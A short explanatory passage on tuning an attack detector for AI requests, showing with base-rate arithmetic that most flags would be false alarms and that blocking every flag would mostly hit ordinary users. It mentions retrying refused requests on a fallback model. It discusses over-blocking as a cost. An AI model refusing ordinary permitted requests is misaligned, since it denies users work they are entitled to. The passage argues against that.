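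The right balance also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Among a million requests, it would flag 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so about 91% of its flags would be false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would mostly affect ordinary users. A later version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes retrying a refused request on a fallback model, which is less disruptive.
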